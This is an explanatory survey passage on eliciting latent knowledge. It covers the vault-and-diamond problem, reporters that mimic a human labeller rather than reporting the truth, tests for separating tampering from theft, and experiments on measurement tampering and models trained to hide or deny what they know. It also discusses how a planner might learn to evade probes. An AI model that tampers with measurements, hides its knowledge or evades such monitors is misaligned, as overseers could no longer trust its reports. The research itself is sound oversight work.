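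Every intervention so far changes the vault or what the labeller can see, but developers can also intervene on the predictor itself. They can take a clip with a perfect fake feed, change the part of the activations that represents the diamond, and rerun the rest of the computation. The forecast stays the same because the feed is fake, so the human simulator's answer does too, but the direct reporter's answer changes.

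Editing the activations lets developers make the two maps disagree whenever they like, without anyone touching a diamond. But the resulting examples are hard to label. No real vault corresponds to the edited state, so nobody can look inside to check whether the diamond is there. The edit itself could serve as the label if the developers knew which activations represent the diamond, but then they would not need to train a reporter to find them.

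A proposal that won one of ARC's prizes is meant to avoid this circle by using the reporter to define the edit. The training procedure makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that switches the reporter's answer to one question, say from "the diamond is there" to "the diamond is gone", and then recomputes everything downstream. A person judges whether the reporter's other answers still make sense together. If the diamond is gone, for example, the pedestal should be empty.

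The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that detects the test by monitoring one fixed part of the predictor's computation as a signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If the signal has changed, the reporter decodes the change as a description of an imagined situation and answers as a person would if told to suppose it. Changing the signal is a much smaller edit than changing a whole representation of the room, so the training procedure selects that edit. The person judging the answers then finds them all plausible, although the edit changed nothing the predictor represents about the diamond.

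This would be harder for a reporter that could read only a small, fixed set of activations for each question. But that restriction may not be possible with some predictors. If a predictor keeps a running list of facts, where it stores the fact about the diamond could depend on which facts it stored earlier.

### Tampering that nobody can stage

Several of these counterexamples share a failure. Write $H_k$ for the simulator of a person who knows the first $k$ tricks. When people stage and label trick $k+1$, $H_k$ disagrees with the direct reporter and gets the new clip wrong, but $H_{k+1}$ gets it right. After people have staged all $K$ tricks they understand, $H_K$ still matches the direct reporter on all the staged data, so the disagreement rate $d$ between them is zero, and more clips of the same kind will not change that.

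Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest hoped to extrapolate from better and better evaluators to the truth. ARC replied that the result may be only a somewhat better evaluator, the same objection already made to evaluation-conditioned training.

So a claim that a reporter will detect unfamiliar tampering needs an assumption that the staged data can't supply. One version is that the predictor's state $z$ contains a single mechanism variable $M$, such that

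$$M(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the footage depends on the diamond,}\\ 1 & \text{if anything has broken that dependence,}\end{cases}$$

and that $M$ takes the value 1 for staged and unfamiliar tricks alike. Training must also choose a reporter that uses $M$ over one that checks for "trick 1, or trick 2, and so on up to trick $K$", since the two agree on every staged clip.

The first part has some merit, because looped feeds, screens and corrupted memory all cut the diamond's influence on the footage and so have the same effect in a causal graph. But a predictor could forecast the footage without computing that common effect, using separate activations for each trick, such as one set for loops and another for memory faults. The memory fault would then be a hidden variable that nobody has intervened on, and even in the linear setting, one such variable is enough for different models to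 fit all the data.

An alternative assumption about W is that the predictor represents the diamond's position in the same way whatever has happened to the camera. If so, a reporter that reads this one variable needs no list of tricks. Limiting the reporter to a single variable would rule out the checklist, which has to read many. We would then need the staged clips, with their independent labels, only to select the right variable. This assumption looks more promising than the other, but it fails if the predictor stops tracking the diamond once it has identified a fake, or if no small set of variables represents the diamond.

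Developers can hedge by training several reporters with different data and penalties, and rejecting any plan on which at least one reports tampering. Christiano and colleagues recommend this in practice. It requires only one good reporter, but in the worst case there is none. Keeping only the reporters that agree would be a mistake, because if training tends to produce human simulators, the simulators will agree with one another.

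Another response is to do without examples of tampering. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using only data without tampering to find the normal reason why the predicted footage shows a diamond, then testing whether that reason still applies to a new plan. The owner would need an independent guarantee that the original data are free of tampering, but would not have to label any tricks. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* notes that with labels for the abnormal cases, this would be ordinary supervised learning, and that there is no generally accepted definition of an abnormal mechanism.

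This approach assumes that tampering works by a different mechanism from the one that normally produces the footage. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* leaves open whether that difference is enough. There may be no test of practical size that can tell the two mechanisms apart, and then no training score could teach a network to do so. A different mechanism also doesn't always mean tampering. A new lock that keeps the diamond safe in a way no earlier clip showed would break the old explanation too, and the owner would have to find out by some other means whether the diamond was still there.

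## Testing a claimed separation, and the results so far

A claimed separation should at least hold in cases where the tester knows what happened, though nobody can test a reporter on tampering that can't be staged. How much testers can learn depends on which cases they include and how they score them.

### Choosing the cases

In the vault with 5% tampering, the human simulator answers correctly on 99.5% of clips and still misses every hidden theft. High overall accuracy is therefore almost no evidence that someone has separated W from S. The tester has to hold out the clips where W and S disagree and score the reporter on those alone.

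In this vault an altered camera always shows a diamond, so a reporter that always answers "no" would be right on all the altered clips. To catch this, the tester also needs clips where the footage looks the same but the diamond is real. Roger and colleagues combine both kinds of case in one score. When every measurement is positive, they call the case a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it did not. Their score, a version of the AUROC statistic, is the probability that the reporter rates a random real positive above a random fake one. A perfect reporter scores 1. The human simulator and the reporter that always answers "no" both score 0.5, the same as chance, because each gives real and fake positives the same answer.

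When fakes are rare, a reporter with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a reporter flags 90% of the fake positives and 5% of the real ones, for an AUROC of 0.925. In 10,000 clips from the vault, it would flag 45 of the 50 hidden thefts and 450 of the 9,000 clips in which the diamond was safe, so ten out of eleven alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if good plans are easy to replace, and Roger and colleagues think it plausible that discarding a fixed share of the most suspicious plans would be enough in practice.

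### Whether each variable responds to its own intervention

A method that returns separate variables for W and T makes a stronger claim, which needs another test. The recovered variable from the first section is near 3 when the diamond is present and near −8 when it is gone. If a guard removes the diamond and leaves the camera alone, that variable should fall by about 11 and the recovered tampering variable should not change. If a technician loops the feed and leaves the diamond alone, only the tampering variable should change.

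Deciding changes to the diamond and the camera by separate coin tosses, as in the staged clips, keeps one change from causing the other. The tester should also compare the full distribution of values, because a variable that rises with tampering in half the clips and falls in the other half keeps the same average. The technician should use some tricks that did not appear in training, since a method that only checks for known tricks would otherwise pass.

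### Why correlation scores mislead

Papers in the field more often report how well the recovered variables correlate with the true ones. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) was the commonest score, with 25 papers relying on it. It pairs each true variable $z_i$ with one recovered variable and averages the strength of the correlations, using the pairing $\pi$ that gives the highest result:

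$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{d}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big|\text{corr}(z_i, v_{\pi(i)})\big|.$$

Suppose a method returns $2W+T$ and $W+2T$, where W is the diamond's position, T is the camera's condition, and the two have equal variance. Both outputs mix W with T. If W and T are independent, the MCC is $2/\sqrt5$, or about 0.89. If their correlation is 0.9, the MCC rises to $2.9/\sqrt{8.6}$, or about 0.99, though the method separates them no better. The score therefore overstates the separation most when tampering and theft go together, which is when the owner most needs to tell them apart. Joshi and colleagues prove that the MCC of such mixtures approaches 1 as the correlation becomes perfect.

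The MCC can also fail to detect lost variables. When Joshi and colleagues kept only one of ten true variables, the MCC was still 1, the maximum, because it is calculated only from matched pairs. A method that recovered only the vault's lighting could therefore get a perfect score.

Random numbers can score well too. In one case with half as many recovered variables as samples, pure noise had an MCC of 0.83. Joshi and colleagues advise distrusting the score whenever the number of recovered variables $m$ exceeds a tenth of the number of samples $n$. That rule looks rough, since their own estimate of the score for noise is about $\sqrt{2\ln m/n}$, which depends much more on $n$ than on $m$. For 4,096 recovered variables, the estimate is 0.91 with 20 samples but only 0.18 with 500. They also advise running the same score on a random encoder and reporting both results, which is safer.

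They prefer $R^2$, the share of a true variable's variation that the recovered variables can predict, when the true variables are correlated. But $R^2$ is robust partly because a high score is easier to achieve. If the recovered variables are $2W+T$ and $W+2T$, each mixes W and T, but together they predict both perfectly, so $R^2$ is 1 for both.

Looking at one recovered variable at a time doesn't solve this. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a clean variable can appear contaminated. Suppose $T = 3W + e$, where W and the noise $e$ each have variance 1. A recovered variable that equals W exactly then predicts T with an $R^2$ of $9/(9+1) = 0.9$, even though it contains no information about the camera beyond what W implies.

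### The T-MEX score

The remedy that Yao and colleagues propose is to hold the other true variables fixed. They begin with a measurement model, a statement of which true variables each recovered variable should depend on. For every recovered variable $v_j$ and true variable $z_i$, they then run a statistical test of

$$v_j \perp z_i \mid \text{all the other true variables},$$

which means that once the other true variables are known, $z_i$ adds no information about $v_j$. T-MEX, short for test-based measurement exclusivity, is the number of tests whose results contradict the measurement model. Lower is better.

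Two variables claimed to be W and T can be checked with four tests, two for each variable. The recovered diamond variable should still depend on W when T is fixed, and should not depend on T when W is fixed. A variable equal to $W^3$ passes both tests, even if tampering and theft are strongly correlated. $2W+T$ fails the second test because it includes T. A human simulator's answer also fails the second test, because when the diamond is gone, the answer depends on whether someone has altered the camera.

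Even a correct representation will sometimes score above zero by chance. If each test wrongly finds a dependence 5% of the time and detects a real one 90% of the time, its expected score in the vault is at most $2\times0.05 + 2\times0.1 = 0.3$.

In a simulation, Yao and colleagues compared three models that were meant to recover one confounder, a variable that influences both a treatment and its outcome. They used 50 datasets of 4,096 observations for each:

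| Model | T-MEX | $R^2$ for the intended variable | $R^2$ for the two others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Poorly trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 and 0.87 |
| Well trained, then deliberately mixed with the other two | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 and 0.66 |

$R^2$ makes the deliberately contaminated model appear to contain less of the other two variables than the clean one does. T-MEX ranks the models correctly, and its ranking matches the order of their errors in estimating a causal effect.

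They also tested T-MEX on videos of ants from an experiment on whether exposure to a pathogen changes grooming. This tested whether the representation captured only the ants' behaviour. Among models that classified grooming with over 80% accuracy, those with a T-MEX of 1 gave more biased estimates of the effect than those with a T-MEX of 0 (p = 0.0047). Random assignment of the exposure provided the independent variation, the second of the four checks, and existing labels of the ants' behaviour provided the names and the correct answers.

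T-MEX needs samples of the true variables, so a vault owner could compute it only on clips where someone knows both W and T. W and T must also vary separately. If tampering occurs exactly when the diamond is gone, fixing W leaves no variation in T, and no test can find a dependence on T. T-MEX also counts dependences without measuring their size, so with enough data a trace of contamination counts as much as a complete mixture. Joshi and colleagues find that T-MEX fails two of their four requirements for a good score and only partly meets the others. None of the 62 papers in their review had used it.

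### Physical systems with known causes

Brehmer and colleagues tested their method on images of a simulated robot arm and coloured lights, and reported that it separated the arm's position from the lights. They generated before-and-after pairs of the kind their theorem requires, which satisfied the first two checks by design. They could name the recovered variables by comparing them with the simulation's record. The fourth check did not apply because there was no human simulator to rule out.

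Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, object that researchers mostly test new methods on synthetic data that fits the methods' assumptions. They instead used a real optical system, a tunnel with a light source at one end and two rotating polarisers that dim the light before it reaches a camera. They control the red, green and blue levels of the light source. Other sensors measure the light, the current and the polarisers' angles. The true causes are the three colour levels and the two angles, which a method has to recover from the images and readings.

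This setup is a reasonable small-scale version of the vault. The colours correspond to the world state, and the polarisers correspond to tampering because they change how the camera responds to the light without changing the light itself. The system is simple enough that a small neural network can imitate its images convincingly. Gamella and colleagues used such a network to make a noiseless copy of the data, to tell whether a method failed because of the real camera or for some other reason.

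They tested three methods:

| Method | Score | Real tunnel | Noiseless copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (Buchholz and colleagues) | MCC, ideally 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive (Buchholz and colleagues) | Errors in the causal graph, ideally 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS (Lippe and colleagues) | $R^2$ with the right cause, ideally 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS (Lippe and colleagues) | Highest $R^2$ with a wrong cause, ideally 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

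The contrastive method used 10,000 images from each of six settings, with the interventions its theorem requires. It did fairly well on the noiseless copy, with an MCC of 0.891, but that score may be inflated because the causes were correlated. On the real images it found almost nothing, and five training runs produced very different causal graphs. Its theorem assumes that the same causes always give exactly the same image, but the tunnel's lights flicker and its sensors add noise. Gamella and colleagues suggest that this noise makes the interventions harder to detect.

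CITRIS failed on both versions, even though its inputs showed which cause had changed at each step. Gamella and colleagues could not find the main reason, though it can't be noise. They left out a selection step from the original work because it requires the true causes, which are unknown in a real problem.

The third method looks for what two sets of sensors have in common. It recovered the colours by comparing the camera with sensors that the polarisers do not affect, which was the only clear success in the experiment. In the vault, the equivalent would be a set of sensors that tampering cannot reach. Without labels, the method failed to recover the polarisers' angles, although the second set of readings in that case was almost a direct copy of each angle. When Gamella and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture using labels, it could read the angles from the images, so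 the information was in the data.

Because the experimenters set each cause themselves, the first check is confirmed independently and the second is taken as given. Scoring against known inputs covers the third, and the experiment doesn't test the fourth. Gamella and colleagues searched widely over training settings and consulted the developers of two of the methods, but they can't rule out that a different architecture or more data would have worked. They also chose methods partly because the code was available. Even so, a vault is a much harder case than a light tunnel with five controls.

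### Measurement tampering in language models

Roger and colleagues ran the most direct test of the vault problem in 2023. They built four datasets on which a language model first learns to predict several measurements. Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they sometimes don't and the model gets no label showing when.

| Dataset | World state | Measurements | AUROC for predicting "all positive" |
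|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond code | A Diamond object remains in the list | Shine, hardness, printed description | 0.93 |
| Generated stories | An AI system in a story meets its profit target | Bank's website, call to the bank, transaction records | 0.91 |
| Text properties | A text meets a stated condition | Three features of a revised version | 0.75 |
| Function correctness | A program is correct | Results of test cases | 0.80 |

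The models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so these results are best read as history.

**Probing for evidence of tampering** uses failed attempts as training examples. If someone hacks only one of two cameras, the footage disagrees, which is a sign of interference even without a label. Roger and colleagues freeze the trained predictor and fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of the predictor's activations, to distinguish untrusted cases with inconsistent measurements from trusted cases. They hope that successful tampering produces activations similar to those from failed tampering, so that the probe also detects tampering when every measurement is positive.

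In **exclusion fine-tuning**, the predictor has one output for each measurement and another for whether all of them are positive. Training this last output on fake positives would teach it to count successful tampering as success, so Roger and colleagues train it only on trusted cases and on untrusted cases with at least one negative measurement. They train the individual outputs on all cases. (One sentence in the paper describes the exclusion the other way round, but the formula and the reasoning require this version.) The researchers hope the last output will rely on whether the diamond is there, which is what all-positive measurements indicate in the trusted cases.

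The paper compares both techniques with simple baselines, such as training on the trusted cases alone, and with a ceiling, a probe trained on the true labels. On the diamond code, four techniques beat the baselines, but the paper is inconsistent about how near they came to the ceiling. One passage says that none was close, and another says that they almost matched it. On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best but was far from perfect, while exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. Some probes trained on trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they rated fakes above real successes. On text properties, probing for evidence of tampering beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling. On function correctness, no technique beat the baselines.

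The results are worst on datasets that lack the structure the probe depends on. In these datasets, a wrong program often passes some tests and fails others without any tampering, so mixed test results are weak evidence of tampering. The same problem could arise in a vault whose sensors often disagree for reasons other than tampering.

The ceiling probe addresses the first check by testing whether the truth can be read from the activations at all, and it was nearly perfect on the stories. The second check is partly met, because the experimenters wrote the kinds of tampering and mixed them with other actions. The trusted labels help with the third check but cannot settle it, because the truth and the measurements agree in every trusted case.

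The benchmark does test the fourth check. In the diamond dataset, the ground-truth labels come from running the code. In the stories, GPT-4 supplied both the measurements and the ground-truth labels, so those labels are only as accurate as GPT-4's reading of the story.

Roger and colleagues excluded from the diamond test set cases where the diamond is present and every measurement is positive, but at least one would have been positive even without the diamond. In the remaining cases with all-positive measurements, tampering and a missing diamond always occur together. A direct reporter and a tampering detector can therefore both score highly, so a high score does not show that a probe has found W. They chose this design deliberately, because either kind of probe would remove the incentive to tamper.

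Nothing in the experiment tried to evade the probes, either. A planner that learned to avoid triggering the probes might also stop leaving the partial failures that the first technique learns from. Roger and colleagues suggest having people produce examples of partial tampering, or training a separate, more careless version of the system in a safer environment.

### When robust measurements do not exist

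These techniques need several measurements that would be reliable if nobody tampered with them. Roger and colleagues raise the objection that some things may be too hard or too expensive to measure this way. The measurements also have to arrive soon after an action, because the training signal can't be delayed for years.

They reply that for many tasks, short-term outcomes that are clear and easy to measure are enough to prevent most oversight failures in which no single mistake is catastrophic. Their example is an AI system that runs a power plant. The worst likely failures are concrete, such as hacking the electricity meters, or buying electricity and reselling it instead of generating any. An overseer with enough independent instruments could detect both.

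They concede that the reply does not cover every case. An AI system doing alignment research might have good intuitions it cannot explain, and people might recognise good research only once the whole problem is solved. Even perfect detection of tampering would not reveal that such a system was holding back, because there would be no reliable short-term measurement to tamper with. The reply therefore works for the diamond and the power plant, but not for some of the work people most want to delegate.

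### Models that hold back what they know

Other experiments deliberately make a model's answers differ from its knowledge. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes on the activations could often still recover the correct answer, including on questions harder than those used to train the probe. The design meets the first check by construction, since the model can answer correctly without the name, and the experimenters can use the name to control when answer and knowledge disagree. The labels are independent because the experimenters know the right answers. But people wrote the rule behind the errors, and the "tampering" is a single word visible in the prompt.

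In the later paper *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) hid the knowledge better. They trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it, and the word appeared in neither its training data nor its prompt. They could recover the word by questioning the model, and also from its activations using sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts a network's intermediate state directly into word predictions.

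A few months later, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One family gave replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The best technique in every setting was a prefill attack, in which the investigator writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue, without examining its activations.

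That is encouraging for secrets a model can put into words, but less helpful for the vault, where the predictor may represent that the diamond is gone without having been trained to report it. Roger and colleagues think that asking a language model directly would solve at least some of their datasets, but would be unreliable when the model can infer more than people can. The training text contains many examples of what people believe about a scene, and none in which the right answer required more than human understanding. The model might then answer a direct question as the human simulator would. The secret-keeping experiments don't test for this, because their secrets are facts people already know how to check.

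### Identifiability theorems for activations

Researchers have also begun to apply identifiability theorems to activations. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) treats the concepts in a language model as hidden variables that influence each other within a step and from one step to the next. For a linear version of this model, it proves that the concepts can be recovered up to order and scale, along with their causal graph. The theorem assumes that the first two checks pass, and because it doesn't fix the order of the concepts, the user must still do the third.

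*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses what such theorems would contribute. One method learns concepts from pairs of texts that differ in a few respects. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method cannot separate them. The second check therefore applies to activations as well as footage.

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about a model's internals into three levels, following Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Applied to a reporter, the levels look like this:

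- **Association.** A probe on the predictor's activations is right about the diamond on held-out fakes. This supports the claim that the activations carry information about W.
- **Intervention.** Editing those activations changes the predictor's forecasts. This supports the claim that the edit has an effect on the cases tested, but not that the edited part is the predictor's only representation of the diamond.
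- **Counterfactual.** On one particular clip, the forecast would have been different if that part had been different. This needs a model of what else would have stayed the same.

Evidence from one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. That figure depends on how verbs such as "encodes" are read, and Joshi and colleagues accept that some of the gap may reflect convention. The distinction still matters for a reporter, because good answers on held-out fakes are evidence only of association. The probe may be detecting the command that starts the loop instead of the missing diamond, in which case it would fail on a plan that used a different trick.

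A variable can also pass a test of association but fail its own-intervention test. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied features that common methods extract from activations, using known concepts such as sentiment and tense. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and changing one feature often affected several concepts, even in idealised settings. Looking only at what made each feature respond would have suggested a clean separation. The third check is assumed to pass because the concepts are known in advance, and the fourth is untested because the experiment contains no misleading sensors.

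However, a reporter may not need a full separation. Joshi and colleagues suggest that editing a single fact requires recovering individual variables, while yes-or-no classification requires recovering only a reversible linear mixture of the true variables. If W has a clean linear representation in that mixture, some weighted sum of the activations gives its value correctly, but finding that sum takes independent labels because the mixture doesn't reveal which one it is.
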